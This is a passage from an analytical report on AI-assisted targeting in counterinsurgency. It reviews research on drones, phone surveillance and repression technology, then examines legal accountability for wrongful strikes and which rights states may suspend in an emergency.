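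An army that uses these systems could measure much of this itself. The Coalition already counted useful tips by province and week, and Shaver and Shapiro only had to compare its charts with the number of civilian deaths. A commander who compared tips with mistaken strikes or arrests in each district every month would soon see whether the software's errors were depriving the army of the information it needs to find them.

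## Can better surveillance make counterinsurgency more selective and more effective?

Better surveillance has helped some armies reduce insurgent attacks, at least for a while. The best evidence comes from American drones in Pakistan and mobile phone masts in Iraq, years before armies had today's AI. There is less evidence that surveillance makes violence more selective. It apparently did in Syria, by helping the government choose which opponents to kill.

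### Why selective violence needs information

Supporters of AI targeting can accept that killing the wrong people often helps insurgents, because they blame such killings on a lack of information. Their argument draws on Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Selective violence punishes individuals for what they did, while indiscriminate violence falls on people because of where they live or who they are. If the army will shell a villager whatever he does, he gains nothing by refusing to help the insurgents and may even be safer with them. He has a reason to refuse if the army punishes only people who help them.

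To be selective, an army has to know who did what, and in Kalyvas's account it learns this mostly from civilians. Few people inform in villages that insurgents control, because it can get them killed, so the army lacks information where it needs it most. Soldiers who know only that a village is hostile tend to attack the whole village. Some informers are also settling private scores over land, debts or jealousy.

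Surveillance could help with both problems. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, argue that drones let the United States gather information in places where it had no troops and credibly threaten individual militants there, which changes the logic of the older wars that Kalyvas studied. If an army relies less on informers, insurgents also have fewer people to kill for informing. Surveillance could also make it harder to settle private scores through false accusations. A man who wants his neighbour's field can lie to a patrol, but he can't easily make the neighbour's phone appear at an insurgent camp. His lie can still do damage if it led to an arrest and the software was later trained on the arrest files.

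Al Nahyan, the Emirati major who proposed using AI to locate insurgent leaders, adds that accurate targeting could end what the American general Stanley McChrystal called "counterinsurgency math", in which killing one innocent person creates several new enemies.

### Finding the civilians near a target

Surveillance can also help an army avoid killing people it is not targeting. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes software demonstrated in 2025 by Palantir, the company behind Maven's main platform. When an officer proposes a target, the software searches the surrounding area for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the No Strike List, a global register of certain civilian sites. Because that list can be out of date, users can add phone locations, aid workers' reports and recent photographs from social media. AI can scan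 this material for signs of civilians, which the officer confirms or rejects.

Detecting that civilians are present is much easier than picking out fighters, because civilians are common. In the invented territory used earlier, 999 of every 1,000 adults are civilians, so a warning that civilians are present would usually be right, and a false alarm would cause only a delay. Missing someone is the dangerous mistake. A family indoors without a phone may leave no trace in the data, and a hurried officer may take the lack of a warning to mean the house is empty. The user also chooses how far the software searches, which records it consults and how often it checks, so a commander in a hurry can make the safeguard very weak.

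Supporters point out that slow checks can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that restrictive rules once made the Americans pass up a chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because for some targets the rules required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If software could provide good evidence in an hour, commanders could keep strict rules and still act in time. This is probably the best practical argument for these tools, and it holds even if software can't recognise a militant.

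The benefit depends on what the army does with the time it saves. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a charity that campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help but sees a tension between speed and thorough checks. She cites a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel used AI to keep up the pace of its strikes in Gaza after it ran out of targets compiled before the war. Deptula himself thinks the tools suit wars with a handful of strikes a day, not a war with China that might involve thousands of targets daily. Israel far exceeded a handful in the first weeks in Gaza, with roughly 430 strikes a day.

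### Drones over Pakistan

The most impressive figures come from the tribal areas of north-west Pakistan, where American drones targeted al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), Mir and Moore associate the drone programme with nine to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area. That area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme, so these estimates amount to reductions of 43% to 62% in attacks and 51% to 86% in casualties.

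The strikes did too little damage to explain a drop of that size. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Insurgents who feared detection by drones moved less, communicated less and trusted one another less, so they had trouble organising attacks. This explanation favours surveillance over firepower, because a commander who stops using his phone is easier to fight even if he is never attacked. Mir and Moore limit their conclusion to "select drone deployments", and their study relies on details of how the United States and Pakistan cooperated. It gives no reason to expect the same results for a government that buys a few drones and has no such partner.

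Johnston and Sarbahi looked at shorter periods, following the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They compared each district with itself over time and allowed for events that affected all seven in a given week. Violence and strikes both rose sharply in the early part of that period, so a simple comparison would make the drones look harmful. They argue that the exact week of a strike depended a lot on chance factors, such as cloud cover, whether an armed drone was free, and the work schedules of the officials who had to approve it.

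Districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week, mostly against civilians. Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that the rate was 23% lower, at 0.68, in weeks with a drone strike. Their model also implies that one strike cut the number of people militants killed or wounded that week from 2.77 to 1.73, though they say this is probably an overstatement. Militants attacked fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of working with the enemy, but the data include only about 22 such attacks.

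The researchers found no reliable effect beyond the week of the strike, and they had no data on recruitment. A group that lay low for a few days, or one that was replacing its dead with angry new recruits, could produce much the same result.

The weekly estimate implies a much smaller benefit than the monthly one. At about 0.2 fewer attacks per strike, the 119 strikes of 2010, the busiest year, would have prevented about two attacks a month, compared with Mir and Moore's nine to 13. The studies count different kinds of attack, which may explain some of the gap. Constant fear of strikes could explain more of it, because militants would also have attacked less in weeks without a strike, and a comparison between weeks would miss most of the effect. The larger estimate could also include the effects of something other than drones.

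Mahmood and Jetter (2019) concluded the opposite, that drone strikes encouraged terrorism in Pakistan. They studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 and used wind to separate cause from effect. Wind affects whether drones can operate and has little obvious connection with terrorism, so if terrorism changes after windy days, the missing strikes are a likely reason. Their conclusion could be true even if strikes suppressed attacks near the place they hit. Johnston and Sarbahi found no sign of militants moving elsewhere, but they looked only within 150 kilometres of the districts hit, and Lahore and Karachi are much farther away.

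The results may not apply outside Pakistan either. Jaeger and Siddique found in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (2011) that drone strikes had no significant effect on terrorist violence in Afghanistan. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (2022) that earlier research deals almost entirely with the short-term effects of this one programme.

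It is also unclear how selective the programme was. An article in War on the Rocks describes residents of the tribal areas who at first opposed the strikes but came to support them between 2009 and 2011, as the targeting became more precise. This doesn't show that most residents felt that way. Over part of the same period, the CIA could not determine the affiliation of about one in four of the people it killed. The fall in attacks doesn't show that the strikes hit the right people, because fear can keep militants off the roads even when many strikes hit the wrong ones. Civilians who knew that the CIA attacked people for fitting a pattern also had reason to stay at home.

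### Phone masts and tips in Iraq

Mobile phones, a cheaper technology, also reduced violence in Iraq. They could have helped either side, since insurgents could use them to coordinate attacks and detonate bombs, while civilians could use them to report insurgents and the Coalition could track the phones. Some insurgents threatened phone companies that were slow to put up masts, so they evidently expected to benefit.

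*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) compares mobile phone mast records from Zain Iraq, the country's largest mobile company, with military records of attacks from 2004 to 2009. In the 63 districts where Zain operated, adding about two masts in a month predicted about one fewer attack the next month, a 10% drop. The effect faded after about two months.

Zain might have built masts where it expected violence to fall. To check this, Shapiro and Weidmann compared masts that brought a signal to new areas with masts that added capacity where phones already worked. If Zain had been predicting these declines correctly, attacks would have fallen around both kinds. In the four months after a mast went live, attacks fell around the masts that brought new coverage by about 40% of the average level, relative to the other masts. A mast cost between $50,000 and $200,000,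 which is little by the standards of military spending.

Attacks with roadside bombs fell most clearly, even though phones gave insurgents new ways to set them off. Shapiro and Weidmann think the main reason was that people could now inform on insurgents from home without being seen. The effect was largest in Sunni areas, where insurgents watched their own community closely and informing was most dangerous. If Coalition eavesdropping alone had caused the drop, it should have been similar across the country. They say they can't test this directly because the records of tips and intercepts are secret.

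If this explanation is right, the phones worked by making it safer for people to volunteer information. That is very different from scoring everyone's call records, and it depends on goodwill that an army can lose, since tips fell after Coalition forces killed civilians. The study supports improving communications in a counterinsurgency, but it provides little evidence that software can replace informers.

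Phone coverage helps counterinsurgents only if the army can act on the tips it receives. Shapiro and Weidmann discuss an earlier study of Africa, which found that new coverage in a 55-kilometre square raised the chance of conflict there the following year by between 0.5 and one percentage point. They suggest that many African governments lacked the means to use tips, although better coverage may also have led to more reporting of violence that was already happening. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, note that insurgents in Afghanistan and India made attacking phone networks central to their campaigns, while those in Iraq wanted the networks kept running. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off masts at night so that villagers could not call in tips.

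### When governments watch their own people

Surveillance can also make a government's violence more selective without making it more just. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) studies killings in Syria's civil war using data that separate targeted from untargeted ones. The government's killings were more targeted where it allowed internet access and more indiscriminate where it restricted access. Gohdes's explanation is close to Kalyvas's theory. Online messages give the security services information about whom to attack, particularly in areas they don't fully control. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but it also deprives the government of that information.

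The government decided both when to cut the internet and whom to attack, so a planned bombardment could have led to the cut rather than the other way round. Even if better information did cause the shift to targeted killing, "targeted" describes how the killers chose a victim, not what the victim had done. If soldiers traced a protest organiser through her messages and killed her, that would be a targeted killing of a civilian. The shift is a real improvement for families who would otherwise have been shelled, but it would get people like her killed.

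*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) provides evidence about arrests in China. In Xu's account, a dictator doesn't know who opposes him because people hide it. The cheapest way to prevent protest is then often to keep most people reasonably content with welfare and public services, so that moderate critics won't join the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the government can jail them and spend less on everyone else.

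More accurate information can lead to more arrests. Suppose, hypothetically, that the police want to detain 100 protest organisers. If only one arrest in 50 catches an organiser, they must arrest 5,000 people, which may cause more unrest than it prevents, so they may build a clinic instead. If better information raises the rate to one in two, they need only 200 arrests and may well go ahead. This is far more selective than mass arrests, but it imprisons 200 people who would otherwise have been free.

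Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that China's central government began funding in 2001. The first phase built population databases, tools for tracking people by their identity cards, and internet surveillance. The second added street cameras. Because counties completed the system at different times, Xu could compare changes in counties that already had it with changes in counties that did not. Where police had the system, local governments spent more on public security and less on welfare and agriculture, and they held more political prisoners.

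Counties that expected trouble might have received the system first, which would make surveillance look responsible for arrests that would have happened anyway. Xu checked for this in several ways, including comparing similar counties, and the results held. However, the study mostly measures the effects of databases and cameras, since police added facial recognition and other AI later. The system it studies is more like Myanmar's checkpoint database than Lavender, and the counties were not at war.

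In *The Sentinel State*, which he discussed in an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that even China controls its people less through facial recognition and location tracking than through the Communist Party's human organisation. If he is right, a government that imports the technology without a comparable organisation should expect much weaker control.

### How far the case holds up

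The studies of Pakistan and Iraq measure attacks by insurgents. Reducing those attacks saves lives, and critics of surveillance should take that seriously. But Johnston and Sarbahi's casualty figures leave out the people the drones killed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* cites independent estimates that American drone strikes have killed at least hundreds of civilians since 2001. A full account would subtract those deaths from the lives saved, but it would not settle whether the strikes were lawful. The rule of distinction applies to each strike, so even if a programme halves the number of attacks, an officer may not kill someone he should have presumed to be a civilian.

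Fewer protests do not necessarily mean that people regard the government as legitimate, so protest counts alone can make surveillance look more successful than it is. Xu's results suggest that a county with good surveillance might have fewer protests because the police have jailed the organisers, while residents' public services get worse.

The successful programmes also had advantages that software can't provide. Drone strikes against specific people in Pakistan reportedly relied on networks of informers, and the United States had Pakistan's cooperation for much of the campaign. The Coalition in Iraq had enough troops to raid a house after a phone call. Software might still help a poorer army, for example by sorting intercepts that nobody has time to read. But if the army can't check what the software finds or reach the place in time, it will be tempted to bomb from a distance.

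Insurgents also adapt. Osama bin Laden told his followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days, and advised them to move to Kunar, an Afghan province where mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft. Mir and Moore attribute the drones' effectiveness to this kind of hiding, because militants who hid could not fight as well. But when fighters give up their phones, a list drawn from phone records also becomes less accurate, and the army may take the fall in attacks as proof that the list is good.

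### What a fair test of AI would look like

Studies of drones, phone masts and police databases provide only indirect evidence about AI targeting, and recent research on AI itself has mostly addressed other questions. The 2026 comparison of strikes in Somalia could not separate Maven's effect from that of looser rules. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel tested how people respond to a machine's advice, not what happens in a district where an army uses it.

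Armies rarely equip every unit at once, so they could learn much more about the software's effects by drawing lots to decide which units get it first. Units still waiting would need the same drones, number of analysts and rules on civilian harm, or differences in those could explain the results. The trial should run for at least a year, because revenge attacks can build up slowly, as they did in Afghanistan, and a short trial could show the software's benefits but end before those attacks increase.

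The results should include insurgent attacks, civilian casualties verified by outside investigators, and the total number of strikes and arrests. Supporters would have a very strong case if attacks and civilian deaths both fell without the army using force more often. If attacks fell but the army killed more civilians, the software would have made the army more effective but not more selective.

Engineers could test software designed to detect civilians without waiting for a new war. They could run it on recorded video and data from past strikes, including some where investigators later confirmed civilian deaths and some where only fighters were present. They could then count how often it would have given a warning in time and how often it would have raised a false alarm. The Kabul strike of August 2021 would be a good place to start, because a member of the Maven team has said the software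 would have saved the ten people who died.

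## Who answers for harm when AI took part in the decision?

In a hypothetical case, an army fighting insurgents uses software that scores residents from 1 to 100. Headquarters has just lowered the cutoff for target nomination from 90 to 80 to get more names. A shopkeeper scores 83, mainly because fighters buy phone credit from him and often call his number. An analyst approves the nomination in a minute, a commander authorises the strike, and a missile kills him in his shop. He had nothing to do with the insurgency, but everyone who handled his file believed he was a fighter.

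A victim's family could blame the state, the commander, the analyst, the engineers or the company that sold the software. The state is in theory the easiest to hold responsible, but a family that lives under it often finds it the hardest to bring to court.

### The state

A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and lawyers widely treat them as binding customary law, according to West (2024) in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. An army's acts are easy to attribute because the army is part of the state, which answers for its soldiers even when they exceed their orders. West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, adds that a state accepts the risk of error when it fields a system based on probabilities.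 The government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software, and a victim's family does not have to find out who made the mistake.

Showing that the strike broke the law is harder. Lawyers generally judge an attack by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, so a mistaken strike is not always a violation. The family would have a stronger case under the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The shopkeeper opened his shop at the same hour every day and nothing made the strike urgent, so the analyst could have spent an afternoon checking him.

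Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that the duty to verify covers the software as well as the target. In her view, a human decision is not enough if the person making it depends on an opaque or poorly tested system. If she is right, an army that never measured the accuracy of its list has already broken the law when an analyst opens a file. West is much more sympathetic to military AI but reaches a similar position. She says commanders may not rely on a system that identifies targets less well than their own staff, and she thinks the law requires an army to use software that does better, if that is feasible. To apply either rule, an army must have compared the software with its staff.

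A state that loses a case must stop the violation, guarantee not to repeat it and make full reparation. But the rules mainly serve claims between states, and the shopkeeper was a citizen of the state that killed him. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled that killings and sexual violence by Myanmar's security forces against the Rohingya minority in 2017 amounted to genocide (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026, *Top UN court finds Myanmar committed state-sponsored genocide against Muslim Rohingya*). The court had not found a state guilty of genocide before in its 80 years, and it ordered compensation and safe passage home for refugees (AFP, 2026, *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court*).

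The Gambia could bring that case in 2019 because the Genocide Convention lets one member state sue another. The Geneva Conventions have no such clause, so nobody could take the shopkeeper's death to the court the same way. Regional human rights courts hear people's complaints against their own governments, but Asia has no such court.

### The commander

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. The commander meant to kill the shopkeeper but thought he was a fighter. Courts differ on whether anything short of intent is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges have generally read their statute more strictly and asked whether the accused was virtually certain of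 the result. Kayuni reads the ICC's cases more loosely and thinks awareness of the risk is enough.

The commander's guilt therefore depends largely on what he knew about the list. If the engineers had told him that nine names in ten were right, and he had no reason to doubt them, he probably committed no crime. If he knew that only one name in seven was right, as in the invented territory described earlier, he was reckless, because he attacked a man he thought was probably a civilian. A court that requires more than recklessness might still hesitate to convict him, because he did not know that this particular man was a civilian.

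Over 100 such strikes, though, he could be practically certain of killing dozens of civilians. It is unclear whether a court would add strikes together like this. If it did, it would have to decide how many errors are too many, because even a list that is 90% right would lead to about ten wrong strikes in 100.

A commander who never asked about the error rate is the most difficult case. Many legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor has to show that the commander suspected the answer and avoided hearing it. West lists what a commander should find out before relying on such a system, including how well it distinguishes fighters from civilians, how often the army updates the data, and whether engineers have set it to err on the side of not attacking. An army could make that list a standing order and then punish an officer for not asking, whatever he believed about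 the shopkeeper.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also criminally liable for his subordinates' war crimes if he knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing them or about to, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because software cannot commit a crime, and if the analyst honestly believed the score, he did not commit one either, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. It would apply if, to meet a quota, analysts were approving names they knew to be wrong, and the commander had heard about it and done nothing.

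The officer who lowered the cutoff is easy to overlook, but the shopkeeper would have lived if the cutoff had been 90. Although the officer had never heard of the shopkeeper and chose only a number, he knew that the names this added would be less reliable than the earlier ones because the software had scored them lower. Whether he was reckless depends on how much less reliable he had reason to think they were.

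### The analyst and the engineers

The analyst did not commit a war crime if he believed the man was a fighter. It would be different if he had seen in the file that the fighters were only buying phone credit, and approved the name anyway to clear his queue. An order to work quickly would not excuse that. Most armies can also punish soldiers for neglecting their duty without proving they meant harm, and this is the most likely penalty here. But if the unit expects 60 approvals an hour, an analyst who spends a minute on each is doing what his officers demanded. Punishing him would give the family someone to blame, but it would not change the cutoff of 80.

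To convict an engineer of helping with a war crime, a prosecutor would at least have to show that the engineer knew the software would contribute to one. Carelessness, such as training the model on arrest files full of innocent people, would not normally be enough. Conviction is also harder because engineers tend to work long before any strike, on tools with lawful uses, and officers usually choose the cutoff score for flagging someone. The case would be stronger against an engineer who hid tests showing that most of the names the software produced were wrong.

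Victims can sue over a defective product without proving a crime, but one American precedent is discouraging for them. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the US government and the makers of the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It held that the rule protecting the government from lawsuits over combat also protected its suppliers.

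### The company

A company can be liable for aiding and abetting a crime, which roughly means giving substantial help while knowing about the crime. Some courts also require that the company wanted the crime to happen. If the strike on the shopkeeper was an honest mistake, there was again no crime to assist. Suppliers run a greater legal risk when they sell to a regime that deliberately persecutes people, though a court must still be willing to hear the case.

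Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued the American company Cisco in 2011 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US federal courts. They alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China's government find and persecute them. The technology was part of Golden Shield, the project whose effect on arrests Xu studied. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute for violations of international law.

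One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law that allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The justices held that this law does not cover people who only help a torturer. Congress could still pass a law that allows such claims. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cisco were true. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had backed a brief for the plaintiffs, criticised the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026).

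Courts in other countries may be more open. In September 2026 Norwegian police said they were investigating the phone company Telenor on suspicion of aiding and abetting crimes against humanity in Myanmar, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). According to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre* (2026), police said Telenor's subsidiary there had repeatedly given customers' traffic data to the regime between the 2021 coup and the subsidiary's sale in March 2022.

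The same week, a Norwegian court allowed a class action against Telenor to proceed. It covers at least 1,253 people and seeks about €9,000 for each, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. The claimants allege that the data led to the execution of an opposition lawmaker, Phyo Zeya Thaw, and the jailing of an activist, the German broadcaster DW reports. They argue that the parent company failed to prevent the disclosures or knowingly authorised them, and that in some cases it recommended complying with the regime's requests (SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*). Telenor says that its employees risked prison, torture or death if they refused, and that it owes no compensation.

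These allegations concern phone records, not AI, but targeting software depends on such records. It may be easier to prove what a phone company knew when it answered requests about particular customers than what a software firm knew when it sold a general-purpose platform years before a strike.

In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism because it had paid armed groups during Syria's civil war to keep a factory running there. The judges also convicted its former chief executive, who received six years in prison, and eight other former employees, according to Schumacher (2026), in *France*. The court fined Lafarge the maximum of €1.125 million for financing terrorism, and the company has appealed along with eight co-defendants (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026)).

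French judges have also looked at surveillance suppliers, and in 2021 they charged four executives of two such companies with complicity in torture. Although the charges did not establish guilt, FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, called them a recognition that judges could examine such companies' role in abuses.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument is that if a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers cannot fully predict it and the officer who uses it cannot fully control it. It would be unfair to blame either of them, and there is no point in punishing the machine. Someone could therefore be wrongfully killed with nobody responsible.

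West thinks these concerns are overblown. She says critics assume that someone could be criminally liable whenever civilians die in a war, which has never been true. She thinks AI should be compared with older weapons, which also pass through many hands before anyone fires them. She accepts that nobody is guilty if hardware or software fails unforeseeably and no human was at fault, but points out that the state may still owe reparations. Her paper, which Canada's defence department partly funded, deals mostly with autonomous weapons, but she also applies the argument to software that recommends targets.

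Her reply is even stronger for scoring systems than for autonomous weapons. Engineers can estimate how many civilians the software will flag, so such errors are foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular shopkeeper. People chose the training files, the cutoff and the one-minute review. If nobody knew the error rate, that was because it hadn't been measured, and someone was responsible for making sure it was.

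But the critics are right about criminal law. Headquarters may have assumed that the analysts would catch mistakes. The analysts may have assumed that the engineers had tested the software, and the engineers that the army would treat the scores as leads. Each was a little careless, but a criminal court can't add their carelessness together to make one person guilty. A card index full of wrong names could produce the same result, so this gap is older than AI, but software can put far more people on the list. To close the gap, a government could compensate the family of every civilian killed this way without finding anyone guilty.

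Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that AI could gradually weaken the legal standard for commanders. Lawyers compare a commander's decision with what a reasonable commander would have done. If fast approvals become normal, a minute's review could come to seem reasonable, and courts might accept as accidents deaths that they would once have treated as violations. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that legal responsibility remains when AI is used but becomes harder to attribute. Their main example, the Minab school strike, comes from a war between states, but the reasoning applies equally to insurgencies. This change in standards is only predicted, and armies could prevent it by setting a minimum time for review.

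### Why cases fail even when the law is clear

The shopkeeper's brother would first have to learn that software was involved, but the army announces only that it has killed a militant and gives no reason. After the raid near Barisha, the victims' representatives could at least dispute the claim that the van had behaved threateningly. The brother has no such explanation to challenge, and if he goes to court, the government may say that the evidence is secret.

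A judge who gets the file may find only a name, a signature and the word "approved". If nobody saved the score, the cutoff and the version of the model, and the engineers have retrained it since, no expert can work out why the man scored 83. US Central Command similarly could not say whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq was one of those in which AI had helped.

Witnesses may not help much, because each can truthfully say that somebody else handled the rest. The engineer didn't choose the target, the analyst didn't set the cutoff, and the commander relied on the analyst.

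Outsiders seldom know how well the software worked. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including Lavender and the policing platform in Xinjiang. It found limited public information about testing for all but two, a welfare-fraud tool in Amsterdam and British police vans with facial recognition. Outside evaluators had examined both, and Amsterdam scrapped its tool after audits for bias. The study relied on public sources, so some of the others may have been tested in secret, but secret tests don't help the families of people harmed.

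Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for checks that exist but don't constrain anybody. The 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza are one example. Another comes from Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read number plates in thousands of US cities. Police who search its data must record why, but investigations have found entries that met this requirement on paper yet were too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper.

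Review of this kind can be worse than none because it shifts the blame. When an analyst signs every nomination, headquarters can cite the signature as proof that a person checked the shopkeeper's file.

### What an investigator would need

An investigator would need to know how the army built and tested the system, and what the system did on the day. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of record "about" a system and the second kind "from" it.

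| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Training files and where the labels came from | Whether the "known militants" included traders who had merely dealt with fighters |
| Test results for each cutoff | How many wrong names the army should have expected |
| A log of changes to the cutoff | Who lowered it to 80, when and why |
| The score, model version and data used that day | Why he scored 83, and whether the phone was really his |
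| What the analyst saw, opened and wrote | Whether he could have noticed that the calls were about phone credit |
| What the commander knew about the error rate | Whether he was honest, careless or reckless |
| The review after the strike | Whether the army corrected his label or fed it back into the model |

Computers can save most of this automatically. It is harder to record what the commander knew, because someone may have told him in conversation, so the order itself should state the latest measured error rate. The army should also keep the records where the units involved can't alter them. One respondent to a survey by Chappidi and colleagues described staff who changed data in bulk to meet their targets, then changed it back after the audit.

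The survey covered 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, mostly in civilian organisations. Record-keeping had changed their organisation, 58 said, and 50 of the 58 thought the change was for the better. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it. The respondents came from an online panel, so the figures are weak evidence about armies, though soldiers under pressure to approve targets would have at least as much reason to evade record-keeping.

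Records can also replace judgement. Analysts who must write a reason for each approval may soon settle on a standard sentence, which a language model could write for them. If supervisors check whether an analyst opened three documents, he will open three to pass the check. The shopkeeper's file would then look complete, and a commander who saw it might be less inclined to ask what the phone calls were about.

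To find out whether analysts are really reviewing the names, inspectors would have to check the names as well as the paperwork. The random samples and planted files described earlier would do this if someone outside the unit ran them. Inspectors should also count rejections, since an analyst who has approved a thousand names and rejected none is probably not reviewing them.

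## What do emergency laws suspend, and what must stay in force?

Inspectors can examine an army's target list only if the law allows it, and governments fighting insurgents often change the law. In an emergency, a state may suspend some rights, including privacy, the usual limits on detention and the freedom to protest. It may never suspend the right to life or the ban on torture. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil rights, also thinks prisoners must always be able to ask a court whether their detention is lawful. Some governments avoid these rules by writing emergency powers into ordinary laws, which can last for decades.

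### How a state suspends rights

Article 4 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state derogate from, or formally suspend, some of its obligations. The treaty had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's page on it. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights works in much the same way.

Suppose a government facing an insurgency in one province wants to collect every phone company's records without warrants and to hold for 30 days anyone its software flags.

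To suspend rights, a government would have to show that the insurgency threatens "the life of the nation". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) says that many disturbances do not meet this test, and that even an armed conflict justifies suspending rights only if it does. The European Court of Human Rights defers more to governments. Its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) says that it usually accepts a government's own assessment and that a crisis in one region can be enough, as in Northern Ireland.

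The government must also proclaim the emergency officially, so that people know the ordinary law no longer fully protects them. Even in a real emergency, it must justify each measure, because Article 4 allows only what the situation strictly requires. The Committee applies that limit to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The government would have to explain why it needs phone records from peaceful provinces, why a judge could not approve a search within a day or two, and why it needs 30 days to question someone.

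No emergency measure may discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. A system like Red Wolf in Hebron, whose database contains only Palestinians, is hard to reconcile with this rule. But nationality is not among the listed grounds, so Israel could reply that it is distinguishing between citizens and non-citizens. The word "solely" also makes the rule hard to apply to scoring software. A model that combines 80 measurements never relies on religion alone, even if a dozen of them are proxies for it. A court would have to examine whom the model flags as well as its inputs.

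Finally, the government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which obligations it has suspended and why. It must do so again if it extends the measures or ends them. European states notify the Council of Europe, as Ukraine did in June 2015, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* factsheet. Notice lets outsiders check the suspension and the reasons for it. The Committee complains that states have often failed to give notice, and that it has sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while reviewing a country's routine report.

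| Right | What a state may do in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Suspend it as far as strictly required, for example by searching phone records without the usual warrant |
| Liberty | Hold people for longer or on wider grounds, but not in secret, and not beyond the reach of a court |
| Peaceful assembly | Ban gatherings, though the Committee thinks ordinary limits are generally enough |
| Fair trial | Simplify procedures, but keep the presumption of innocence and trial by a court |
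| Life | No suspension; the European Convention excepts deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and slavery | No suspension |
| Thought, conscience and religion | No suspension; the Covenant's ordinary limits on religious practice still apply |

A derogation could therefore make it lawful to collect the phone records of the shopkeeper in the earlier example, but it could not widen the army's power to kill him. That power still depends on whether there is an armed conflict and, if there is, on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

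### Why a prisoner must still reach a court

The right to challenge detention is part of the Covenant's right to liberty, which is not among the rights that states may never suspend. The Committee argued in General Comment 29 that the right to challenge detention must stay in force anyway, because rights that cannot be suspended need procedures to protect them. Torture and secret killing happen mostly to prisoners whom no outsider can see, so a government that could keep prisoners away from judges could break the ban on torture with little risk of discovery.

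The states that drafted the Covenant could have put prisoners' right to go before a judge on the list of rights that can never be suspended, but they did not. The Committee's general comments carry weight but do not bind states. Even if this right can be suspended, a government would have to show that it could not fight the insurgency if judges were allowed to hear prisoners, and few could. The Committee lets states adjust how courts and other remedies work in an emergency, as long as the remedies remain effective.

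The European Court of Human Rights reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It weighs whether judicial control was practicable, how quickly a court decided and what other safeguards the prisoner had. It accepts that a state under attack would be "defenceless" if it had to provide every safeguard from the first day, but it expects more safeguards as the danger recedes.

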